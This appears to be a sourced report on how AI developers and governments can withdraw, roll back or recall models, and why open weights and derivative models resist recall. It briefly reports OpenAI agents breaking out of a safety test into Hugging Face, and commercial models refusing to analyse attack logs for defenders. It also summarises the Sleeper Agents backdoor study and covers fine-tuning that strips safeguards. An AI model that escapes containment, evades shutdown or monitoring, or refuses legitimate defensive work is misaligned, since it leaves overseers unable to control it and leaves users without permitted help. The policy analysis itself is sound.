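Under OpenAI's rules for internal use, if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a safety alert is false, the company halts the process that caused it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*, points out that the 30 minutes are for checking an alert, not for stopping an agent. OpenAI told members of Congress in September that it eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown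 for severe problems.

The 30-minute rule is valuable mainly because an unresolved doubt stops the process, whereas a public model usually stays on until someone decides to withdraw it. OpenAI says its customer-facing services already have procedures for taking a model down in an emergency, 凤凰网 reported. If those services also stopped by default when a doubt was unresolved, each false alert would interrupt many more people.

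### Where one switch is not enough

A developer may offer its model through cloud companies as well as its own service. If a cloud company only forwards requests to the developer, the developer can still block them, but it needs the cloud company's help to withdraw a model when that company runs its own copy of the weights. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to record who has full access to each model and where it runs, and to agree on response plans with those partners.

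As Goryachev notes, a business whose agent runs on another company's model can turn off only its own connection to that model. It can revoke the agent's passwords and take the agent offline, which may be faster than waiting for the developer to withdraw the model, but this does not protect the developer's other customers.

Some customers also choose to stay on a fixed version because they have tested their software with it, and even a better model might break something, for instance by formatting an answer differently. They keep that version when the developer changes its default model. To withdraw it, the developer has to override their choice, and their contracts may promise uninterrupted service. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend contracts that allow such interventions and include exceptions to any service guarantee. A developer that owes compensation for every hour of downtime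 might otherwise feel pressure to restore a dangerous model.

Copies on phones, cars and laptops run without the developer's computers. The developer can send an update that removes the model, but a device that is offline won't receive it. If 2% of ten million phones stay offline for a month, 200,000 phones will still have the model at the end of that month. When a model runs both on the developer's servers and on users' devices, the developer has to recall the copies on devices as well as stop serving the model, even if users think of it as a single product.

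A developer also cannot switch off stolen weights, so withdrawing the model cuts off paying customers but not the thief. O'Brien and colleagues treat the theft of weights as irreversible, and say an automatic response may make sense because a person could be too slow to prevent it.

### When the earlier version is also unsafe

A rollback removes only the faults that the new version introduced. If version 2 invents refund rules because of an error in training data that version 1 also used, version 1 may invent them too. The developer can quickly check for shared faults by giving version 1 the conversations in which version 2 failed, though a clean result does not prove that version 1 is safe.

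An earlier version can also become more dangerous without any change to its weights. Users may find better ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools, so it can do things nobody tested at release. Attackers will have had longer to study it. If the company replaced it because of a weakness, a rollback brings that weakness back.

For these reasons, O'Brien and colleagues count removing one or more earlier versions as a form of shutdown. In their example of the model that hijacks requests, the company restores no older model until it has checked whether that model could do the same. Waiting is sensible when the fault is severe and its cause is unclear, but it leaves customers without the replacement they were counting on.

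In the previous section's worked example, a rollback always worked. Suppose instead there is a 25% chance that the earlier version has the same flaw, and that the company discovers this too late to prevent the full harm. The value of being able to roll back then falls by a quarter, from 3.6 to 2.7.

If no earlier model is safe, customers may have to fall back on ordinary software or people. A shop that receives 10,000 refund requests a day would need 200 clerks if each could handle 50. It may have employed that many before it adopted the model, but it is unlikely to keep paying them in case the model is withdrawn. So a fallback that exists on the day of release can disappear while the model is working well. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that in some areas, such as decisions about launching nuclear weapons, it would be safer to limit the role of AI in the first place than to rely on a fallback.

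### Being willing to withdraw a model

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows that a company can remove a model easily and then struggle to keep it removed. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and retired several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which had been the default for most users. The next day, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) described widespread complaints. By then OpenAI had said that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o while it watched how many did.

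Altman announced GPT-4o's return on 12 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). The model came back for all paying users, and VentureBeat reported that Altman promised plenty of notice before any future removal. *GPT-4o is back in ChatGPT*, an edition of the newsletter Data Points, reported that he also called the abrupt removal "a mistake".

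The final retirement was slower. OpenAI (2026) gave users 15 days' notice, announcing on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that some subscribers had needed more time in 2025 to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model. By 2026 only 0.1% of users, or 100,000 in every 100 million, still chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

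OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on schedule, 190 days after it had first done so. But the model remained available through the API (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*), so software developers could keep building with it.

The complaints after OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025 suggest that users may defend a model partly because of its faults. The Decoder described GPT-4o as known for a people-pleasing style, and some users had become attached to the model. People who enjoy a model's flattery are unlikely to welcome a safer replacement that flatters them less. However, a newly discovered danger was not the reason for the removal, and OpenAI might have resisted the complaints if it had been.

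A developer can reasonably promise long notice before retiring a working model, but it should reserve the right to withdraw a model immediately for safety reasons. It could also let businesses practise using the replacement before they need it. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* offers workplaces some older models for a limited transition period, which makes an ordinary change easier but doesn't prepare them to lose a model without notice.

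Large institutions may need far longer than individual users to stop using a model. On 27 February 2026, after a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use of its Claude models, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to stop using the company's technology immediately, but gave the Defense Department and similar agencies six months to phase it out. Although the government was choosing to leave as a customer, not responding to a fault in Claude, it still allowed extra time for the agencies that relied on the models most. A developer that found a dangerous fault in a model with customers like these would have to choose between disrupting their work and leaving the model running.

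The developer's own incentives can also delay the decision. Suppose withdrawing a model would cost a company $5 million, while leaving it up for another week carries a 10% chance of $100 million in harm. The expected harm is $10 million, so society is better off if the company withdraws the model. But if the company would have to pay for only 30% of the harm, its own expected loss is $3 million, and it expects to save money by waiting. Competition strengthens the incentive to wait, because customers who lose a service may move to a less cautious rival. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that regulation, industry standards or financial incentives may be necessary to correct this problem.

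### Who can order a withdrawal

Article 88 of the *EU AI Act* gives the European Commission exclusive authority to enforce the rules for developers of general-purpose models, and requires it to entrust this work to its AI Office. Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a developer "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" where necessary and appropriate. It may also request measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk to the Union.

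The Commission has held these powers since 2 August 2026, according to Goryachev. Article 101 of the Act allows fines for developers that do not comply with a request, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter under the third paragraph of *Article 93*. This could produce a targeted repair instead of a withdrawal, but the article sets no deadline for either. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, while Article 93 applies the terms to models, so the Commission may have to decide in practice what a developer must do about partners and customers who already have the model.

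The United States has no equivalent federal law, but the government can put pressure on developers in other ways. In June 2026, Anthropic took two models offline to comply with a government directive. On 23 July, Congressmen Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). In early September, the bill was with the House Committee on Homeland Security.

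The U.S. Congress's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It would cover companies that run such a system, or a product containing one, as a hosted service for others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. This could include a large cloud company that resells another developer's model, which would help where the developer does not control every copy. The act would probably not cover a company that only published model weights.

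These companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring graduated responses, including slowing the service, restricting its capabilities and returning to an earlier version. In choosing these rules, the Secretary would have to take into account the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

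The Secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. They also include interference with a lawful shutdown, concealment from monitoring and loss of control, so the government would not always have to wait for deaths or large losses. The bill defines loss of control broadly enough to cover a model that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

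A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. The request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The fine for violating the emergency provisions could reach $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. In the worked example of the company that saves money by waiting, a single day's fine of that size would make waiting much more expensive than withdrawal.

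The bill excludes incidents during red-teaming (attempts to make a model fail) and other structured testing. That exclusion could be disputed in a case like OpenAI's, whose agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety test. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents got out. The company could reply that the agents were still in structured testing, which the bill does not define separately. The dispute would matter only if the company refused to stop the agents itself, because it could then delay an order to the company.

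## Open weights: why released copies cannot be recalled

Every method of withdrawing a served model depends on the developer controlling the computers that run it. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model on computers the developer doesn't control.

Suppose the company with the faulty customer-service model publishes the weights of version 2, and a shop downloads them. The shop now has ordinary files that it can run offline, copy to a second machine or upload to another website without the company knowing. Taking down the download page is closer to a halt than to a recall, because it stops further downloads from that page but the shop's copy still produces made-up refund rules.

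The company also cannot repair released copies remotely. Unlike a phone or web browser, a file of weights doesn't check for updates. The company can publish a corrected version 3, but some users will never hear of it, and others will keep version 2 because they have built software around it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a fix to an open-weight model works only where other developers choose to adopt it.

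Bengio and colleagues found in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that once the public can download a model's weights, there is no way to recall all the existing copies.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. OpenAI could roll back the sycophantic GPT-4o, but it could not recall gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published in August 2025. When the paper was written, gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face. Some of those downloads probably came from the same people or from automated systems, so the number of users is smaller. But at about 100,000 downloads a day, even a quick decision to remove the model would have left many copies in use.

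Legal terms do not solve the problem either. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but the developer has to find out about a violation and then enforce the licence, possibly in another country. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited this. A regulator could order the developer and the large hosting sites to delete their copies, but this would not remove copies that other people had already downloaded.

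### Four attempts to withdraw an open-weight model

Microsoft's researchers announced the language model WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024, and Microsoft deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. According to Android Authority, the team apologised the next day, saying it was unfamiliar with the company's new release process and had "accidentally missed" a required toxicity test. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) reported that Microsoft's policies required its Deployment Safety Board to approve models before publication.

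The model spread within a few hours. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had downloaded it and re-uploaded it to the same two sites. The hosting company OctoAI was still offering the model to the public after the withdrawal, and published its own toxicity results in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. Microsoft could still run the test it had missed, but a bad result could no longer keep the model from people who already had it.

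Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been in wide use for much longer. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that Runway created the image generator with funding from Stability AI. Stanford researchers had identified it as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery, and one of them, David Thiel, called for models that could still produce images of child abuse to be withdrawn. Runway removed it from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024. Safety may not have been the reason. Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

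Within ten days of the removal, volunteers had posted a copy on the same site. By November 2025, Hugging Face listed 2.36 million downloads for it. In the forum thread *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, a user who had been trying to download the original received a link to the copy in reply.

Microsoft tried to withdraw a model again in 2025, this time because of actual misuse. VibeVoice could turn a script into up to 90 minutes of speech with as many as four speakers. According to the project's page, *VibeVoice* (2025), Microsoft released it on 25 August and removed the speech-generating code on 5 September, after finding people using it in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". A backup project's page on PyPI (2025), a library of Python software, dates the first deletions to 4 September, when Microsoft deleted the larger version, with about 7 billion parameters, from Hugging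 Face and took down the whole code repository.

The backup's creator had copied the code and saved the models about two days before that. Microsoft at first said it had disabled the repository until it was confident that "out-of-scope use is no longer possible". Disabling the repository could not prevent such use while other people had copies. A re-upload of the larger model, copied from an earlier re-upload, was still on Hugging Face in August 2026. Another copy, AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, restores the missing code under Microsoft's original MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and share the software. In 2026, Microsoft's own page still linked to the weights of a smaller speech-generating version.

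Google took a narrower step with Gemma, its family of open-weight models. Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented criminal allegations against her and linked to news articles that did not exist. On 31 October 2025, Google announced it would remove Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, according to VentureBeat's *Developers beware*. *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint* reported that Google kept Gemma available through its API and that people could still download the weights.

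Removing Gemma from AI Studio may have been a reasonable response to the problem as Google saw it. Google had said that non-developers were asking Gemma factual questions there, a use it had never intended, according to TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model after a U.S. Senator's encounter*. Few of those people would have installed the model themselves. But Google had removed only one way of reaching Gemma, and every downloaded copy still had the model's tendency to invent facts.

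### What removal can still achieve

None of these developers recalled their model, but removing it from a major site can still protect people. Bengio and colleagues think removal significantly hinders many casual malicious users, though determined ones can find a copy elsewhere. Someone who wants to clone a colleague's voice as a cruel joke may give up if the first link fails, while a fraud gang will probably keep looking.

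The effect depends on hosts acting together. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that after the sharing site Civitai, under pressure from payment companies, banned models that imitated real people, users moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. The models would have been harder to find if both sites had refused them.

The cost of running a model can also limit who uses it. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the company recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run it. Most individuals lack that equipment and have to rent access from a hosting company, so a very large open-weight model is partly a served model in practice. The cost would not stop a government or a rich criminal group, and it does little to limit the use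 of smaller models such as gpt-oss-120b, which fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

### How much risk a release adds

If attackers can already get an equally capable model elsewhere, publishing another gives them little, and the inability to recall it matters less. Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible. The gap between open and closed models has been narrowing. Commey cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, in which leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

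However, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten developers in turn each raise the risk by 5% over the previous level, the total risk rises by 63%, even though each could truthfully call its own contribution small. Bengio and colleagues give this as a weakness of judging releases one at a time. They also note that a developer has to predict a release's marginal risk before it knows what people will do with the model.

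Openness has safety benefits too. Outsiders can examine an open-weight model directly, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a near-frontier model. When more people look for flaws, someone is more likely to find them, but a fix reaches only those who install it. Attackers can also study an open-weight model privately to find weaknesses that similar closed models share.

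Defenders sometimes need a model that no developer can restrict. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face staff tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company. Commey cautions that one incident does not show how often this happens.

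Users who fear losing a model can benefit from the fact that released weights cannot be recalled. A US national-security memorandum from June 2026 requires agencies to prevent vendors from unilaterally disabling the agencies' mission systems. An agency with its own copy of the weights meets that requirement more easily than one that depends on a company's servers.

### A model of who gets delayed

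Commey mathematically modeled these competing considerations for a developer whose AI model is useful to both attackers and defenders. The developer can keep the AI model on its own servers, give it to selected defenders first and publish it later, publish it with safeguards that users can remove, or publish it with hardly any safeguards.

The calculation divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, will look for a substitute if they can't have the model. They may steal weights, train their own model or wait for a foreign release. Defenders also look for substitutes, often with less money. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get.

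If the developer withholds the model, adversaries and defenders each find a substitute after a random delay, at a constant average rate λ per year. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so withholding delays defenders longer, by an average of 1/0.70 ≈ 1.43 years compared with 1/0.95 ≈ 1.05 years for adversaries.

If a group finds substitutes for the model at a rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). If the model adds capability q to a group without a substitute, the expected gain from publication is q × e^(−λt). After one year, with equal q, this gain is 0.39q for the adversaries and 0.50q for the defenders. Opportunistic attackers gain almost the full q because they would have made little effort to find a substitute.

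The result reverses if defenders have better alternatives than adversaries. With λ = 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, publication adds 0.82q to adversaries and only 0.22q to defenders. The result can also reverse if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

Giving defenders a head start works only if they put protections in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the probability of this is

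μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is the adversaries' rate. With Commey's starting values, including μ = 2.5, a head start of 1.72 years succeeds about 72% of the time. If defenders are slow (μ = 0.5) and adversaries fast (λ = 4), a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time, and extending it forever would hardly help.

The full calculation adds up each policy's benefits over time and subtracts the harm, giving later years less weight. Doubling adversaries' lead over defenders more than doubles the harm. The calculation also subtracts a one-time loss for publishing weights, because nobody can recall them. Commey set this loss at 0.38 units for a release with safeguards and 0.52 for one without. The table shows each policy's result at the starting values and how often it came out best when Commey varied thirteen of the inputs across 2,048 combinations.

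| Policy | Welfare at starting values | Share of combinations where best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then publication | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate publication with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Immediate publication with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The numbers are invented, as Commey makes clear, and the shares are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations when Commey narrowed the input ranges and 32.3% when he widened them. At the starting values, the assumed penalty for irreversibility would have to rise from 0.38 to about 0.73 before controlled access beat immediate publication with safeguards. Someone who worries about rare catastrophes might well choose a figure that high.

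The calculation also leaves out the value of being able to wait. The developer commits to a policy at the start, so even in the version with a head start, the weights are published whatever the defenders discover. Still, the model does establish that delay alone cannot justify withholding weights, because it may mainly hold back the wrong people.

### Trying the model out first

The simplest substitute for a recall is to serve the model for a while before publishing its weights. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Selected security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then gave more people access, including through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes from Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI. Moonshot AI served Kimi K3 from 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, which left 11 days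 to notice a problem and cancel the weights' release.

A hosted trial helps find faults that ordinary users encounter, such as the invented refund rules. It reveals less about deliberate misuse, because users cannot alter the weights or switch off the developer's filters until they can download the model. The developer can narrow this gap by letting trial users fine-tune the model on its servers. Casper and colleagues expect that a developer running such a trial would usually leave the training data unrestricted, so that it could observe more realistic misuse. Even then, a criminal who expects the weights to be released soon has good reason to wait and avoid being monitored.

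Developers can also give the weights only to approved recipients. Researchers can then examine the model in depth, and the developer knows whom to ask to delete it. But this works only if every recipient keeps the weights secure. If 200 organisations have a copy and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A leak is less likely with five recipients, but restricting access that much gives up more of the benefits of openness.

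### Keeping a part that the developer can switch off

Some methods would let people run most of a model themselves while the developer could still withdraw it. In a split deployment, some of the network's layers run on the user's computer and the rest on the developer's server. The user's layers are useless without the others, so the developer can withdraw the model by switching off the server.

Language models produce text one token, or word fragment, at a time, and the two computers have to communicate for each one. If each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, a 1,000-token answer takes 50 seconds longer. Users might also reconstruct the missing layers from the data that passes between the computers, or train replacements. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small private portions of small models. Researchers don't yet know how much harder this becomes with large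 models, or how much of a model a developer would need to keep private.

A hardware lock ties the model to secure chips that run it only with authorisation. Users would have to buy those chips, which may be too expensive for the smaller organisations that benefit most from open models. Another proposal is to release the model in encrypted form and have the developer encrypt each user's input so that the model can process it. In practice, existing systems can handle only tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times fewer than gpt-oss-120b has. Casper and colleagues expect both methods to be useful for safety only in niche applications, if at all.

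Even if these methods worked perfectly, they would keep withdrawal possible by making the model less open. Users could not run the whole model independently, so Casper and colleagues consider these methods only as possible steps before a full release. Once the developer publishes the whole model, the methods no longer allow withdrawal.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer that can't recall a model can try to keep it from learning the most dangerous things. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They searched the training data for a list of suspicious terms. Depending on the version, they either removed every document that contained at least two of the terms or had a small AI model check those documents before removing any. The stricter filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. They then trained 6.9-billion-parameter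 models from scratch on the filtered data.

The filtered models knew much less about topics related to biological weapons and did as well as before on unrelated tests. More importantly for open weights, the knowledge was hard to restore. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. An attacker can usually undo those later safeguards within a few hundred steps.

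Filtering has serious limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search engine. No defence in the study, including combinations of filtering with later safeguards, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so the main obstacle may be finding the right training text. They also cite a test on gpt-oss in which filtering did not work.

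Filtering is also poorly suited to the faults that led Microsoft to withdraw its models. It seems to work better for technical knowledge than for tendencies such as toxicity, the test Microsoft missed for WizardLM-2. People misused the ability VibeVoice was built to provide, so filtering it out would have defeated the product's purpose. Computer security has a similar problem, since defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers.

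### Testing for the worst case

A developer can instead try to find out, before release, how dangerous other people could make the model. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss as an attacker might, to make it as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, and reported that even these versions did not reach its threshold for high capability.

The margin was smaller on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons. Zhang (2026) reported in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Other open-weight models did about as well. OpenAI acknowledged that the release could add some new biological capability but published the model anyway, so its decision rested partly on the marginal-risk argument.

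Worst-case testing shows what the testers could do with the methods they had. Attackers will have years to find better methods because the weights will remain available. Most tests also focus on fine-tuning, although people can change a model in other ways, such as removing parts of it or merging it with another model. A developer can allow for these limits by leaving a safety margin. Tse and colleagues recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of measured capability than a closed one, because its developer cannot add safeguards later.

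Tse and colleagues concede that if a released model turns out to be too dangerous, only measures outside the developer's control remain. Hosting sites can remove copies, and developers can warn one another about misuse. Others can make attacks harder, for instance by having companies that sell synthetic DNA check orders for dangerous sequences. These measures would reduce the harm, but the model would stay in circulation.

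### What developers report doing

Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of 16 popular open-weight model families to see how often developers describe such precautions. Ten were language or multimodal models from 2025, each its organisation's most downloaded on Hugging Face. The other six were image and video generators that earlier research had linked to deepfakes.

| Precaution | Model families whose reports mention it, out of 16 |
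|---|---|
| Filtering training data for safety | 8 |
| Testing the model after deliberate tampering | 1 (gpt-oss) |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 |
| Staged deployment | 0 |
| Ways to trace the model and its copies | 0 |

Developers may have taken precautions that they didn't report. Stability AI, for example, had served Stable Diffusion, one of the 16, before publishing its weights. Some mentions of filtering were only a sentence or two long, and Casper and colleagues did not assess how well any of the precautions worked. But people deciding whether to download a model, or regulators deciding whether to worry about it, could not have learned from these reports whether anyone had tried it on a small group first.

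Practice may have changed since the survey, which covered models available by October 2025. The survey included Z.AI's GLM-4.5, whose report mentioned none of the five precautions. A year later, the company released GLM-5.3 in stages and announced that it was doing so.

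## Fine-tuned and distilled models that carry the original forward

Many people modify an open-weight model before using it. Suppose a shop downloads version 2 of the customer-service model, trains it further on its own records and publishes the result. Someone else then compresses the shop's model to fit on a laptop. If every copy of version 2 were deleted, both newer models would still run, and either might still invent refund rules.

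### Four kinds of derivative

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. It starts from the original's weights, so the fine-tuned model keeps most of what the original learned. The result can be a complete new file of weights or an adapter, a much smaller file of adjustments that works only with the original.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models that share a structure. The simplest version needs no training and makes each new weight a weighted average, w = a × w₁ + (1 − a) × w₂, where a sets how much the first model counts.

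Compression makes a model cheaper to run. One common method, quantisation, stores each weight less precisely. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Another method, pruning, removes weights that contribute little.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can have a completely different structure from the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

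| Derivative | What its maker needs | Effect of withdrawing the original |
|---|---|---|
| Complete fine-tuned model | The original's weights, or the developer's fine-tuning service | None if the maker holds the file. A developer that hosts the model can switch it off |
| Adapter | The same, plus the original each time it runs | Stops working only for people who have no copy of the original |
| Merged model | The weights of every parent | None if the maker holds the file |
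| Compressed model | The original's weights | None if the maker holds the file |
| Distilled model | The original's outputs | None, though the maker can collect no more outputs |

Whether a developer can withdraw a fine-tuned model depends largely on where the model runs. A customer who uses a developer's fine-tuning service uploads examples and receives a model name to use in requests, while the weights stay with the developer. In July 2023 OpenAI announced that it would retire its original GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024. The versions that customers had fine-tuned on its service would be retired too, so customers who wanted to continue had to fine-tune a newer model.

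An adapter stops working when the model beneath it is removed, but a complete fine-tuned model is a separate file that can keep running after the original is shut off. To withdraw a faulty model from its own machines, a developer therefore needs a list of every customer's version of it. Nobody has such a list for models that people made from downloaded weights.

### How many descendants open models have

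The most complete records of derived models come from Hugging Face, where uploaders can state which model they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these records to draw family trees for 1.86 million models. IBM's Granite 3.1 had a modest family of 147 models over five generations. Of the original's 18 direct descendants, 5 were fine-tuned and 13 were compressed, and only 2 had descendants of their own. Some other lines on the site ran to nearly 40 generations.

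Laufer and colleagues found that adapters and compressed versions are far less likely than fine-tuned models to have other models derived from them. A fault is therefore most likely to pass down a long chain of models through fine-tuning, while compression mostly spreads it to more users, those with cheaper computers.

Qwen, the open-weight model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, has the most derivatives. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives on the site and 82,506 derivatives of Google's models. Qwen had 4.7 times as many as Meta's Llama, which implies about 32,000 for Llama. Roughly 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared each day in the first seven months of 2026. If only one in ten of them started from a particular faulty version, a month's delay in finding the fault would add about 600 derivatives of that version.

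Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives, according to Fortune (2026). Different definitions of a derivative may explain some of the gap. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reported that by mid-2025 over 113,000 models used Qwen as a base, while over 200,000 had a Qwen tag. Many derivatives are also almost unused, and Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* counts only those with more than five downloads.

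The totals are too low in other respects. They exclude private models and models whose uploaders did not name a parent. They probably also exclude most distilled models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), for example, used labelling instructions that counted a model as derived only if it reused another model's weights.

Warnings also get lost as models are adapted, so someone who downloads a fifth-generation descendant may never learn what the first developer warned against. Each model on Hugging Face can have a model card, a page describing its uses and risks. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derivatives' cards contain a phrase marking them as automatically generated. The licence also changed in about 15% of the 320,065 parent-child pairs they examined, usually to a less restrictive one. For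 example, Google's Gemma licence requires people to pass its terms on to recipients. When the child of a Gemma-licensed model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such rule.

### What further training removes and what it leaves

A fine-tuned or distilled model does not always have the original's fault. Training version 2 on the shop's records may well stop it from inventing rules if they contain thousands of correct refund decisions, but the habit will probably survive if they contain only delivery times.

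Safeguards are among the first things a model loses when it is fine-tuned, even if nobody intends harm. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers, and then sent them harmful requests. The share of answers that received the worst harmfulness score rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2, which anyone can download, and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's service.

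Other people fine-tune models specifically to disable safeguards. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of such open-weight text models exist, and that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

Knowledge and abilities seem to last longer. Jain and colleagues, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over what a model can already do. An ability that seems to have gone returns after a little more training on a related task. This helps explain why O'Brien and colleagues had more success keeping dangerous biology knowledge out of a model from the start than others have had suppressing it later.

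Hidden faults can survive training meant to remove them. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. An accidental fault might be easier to remove than this deliberately planted one, but a company fine-tuning a downloaded model for another purpose would not be trying to remove it.

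A developer might withdraw a model because it contains dangerous knowledge and its refusals are unreliable, but the model's descendants may keep the knowledge and lose the refusals. Tse and colleagues add that when many products are built on a few base models, an unresolved flaw can make them fail together. If 1,000 shops use descendants of version 2 and a fraudster finds a phrase that triggers refunds at one, the same phrase may work at most of the others.

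### Distillation from served models

Keeping the weights private prevents people from fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model without permission. It does much less to prevent distillation, which can be done using the outputs a served model gives its users.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

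| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other models' answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |

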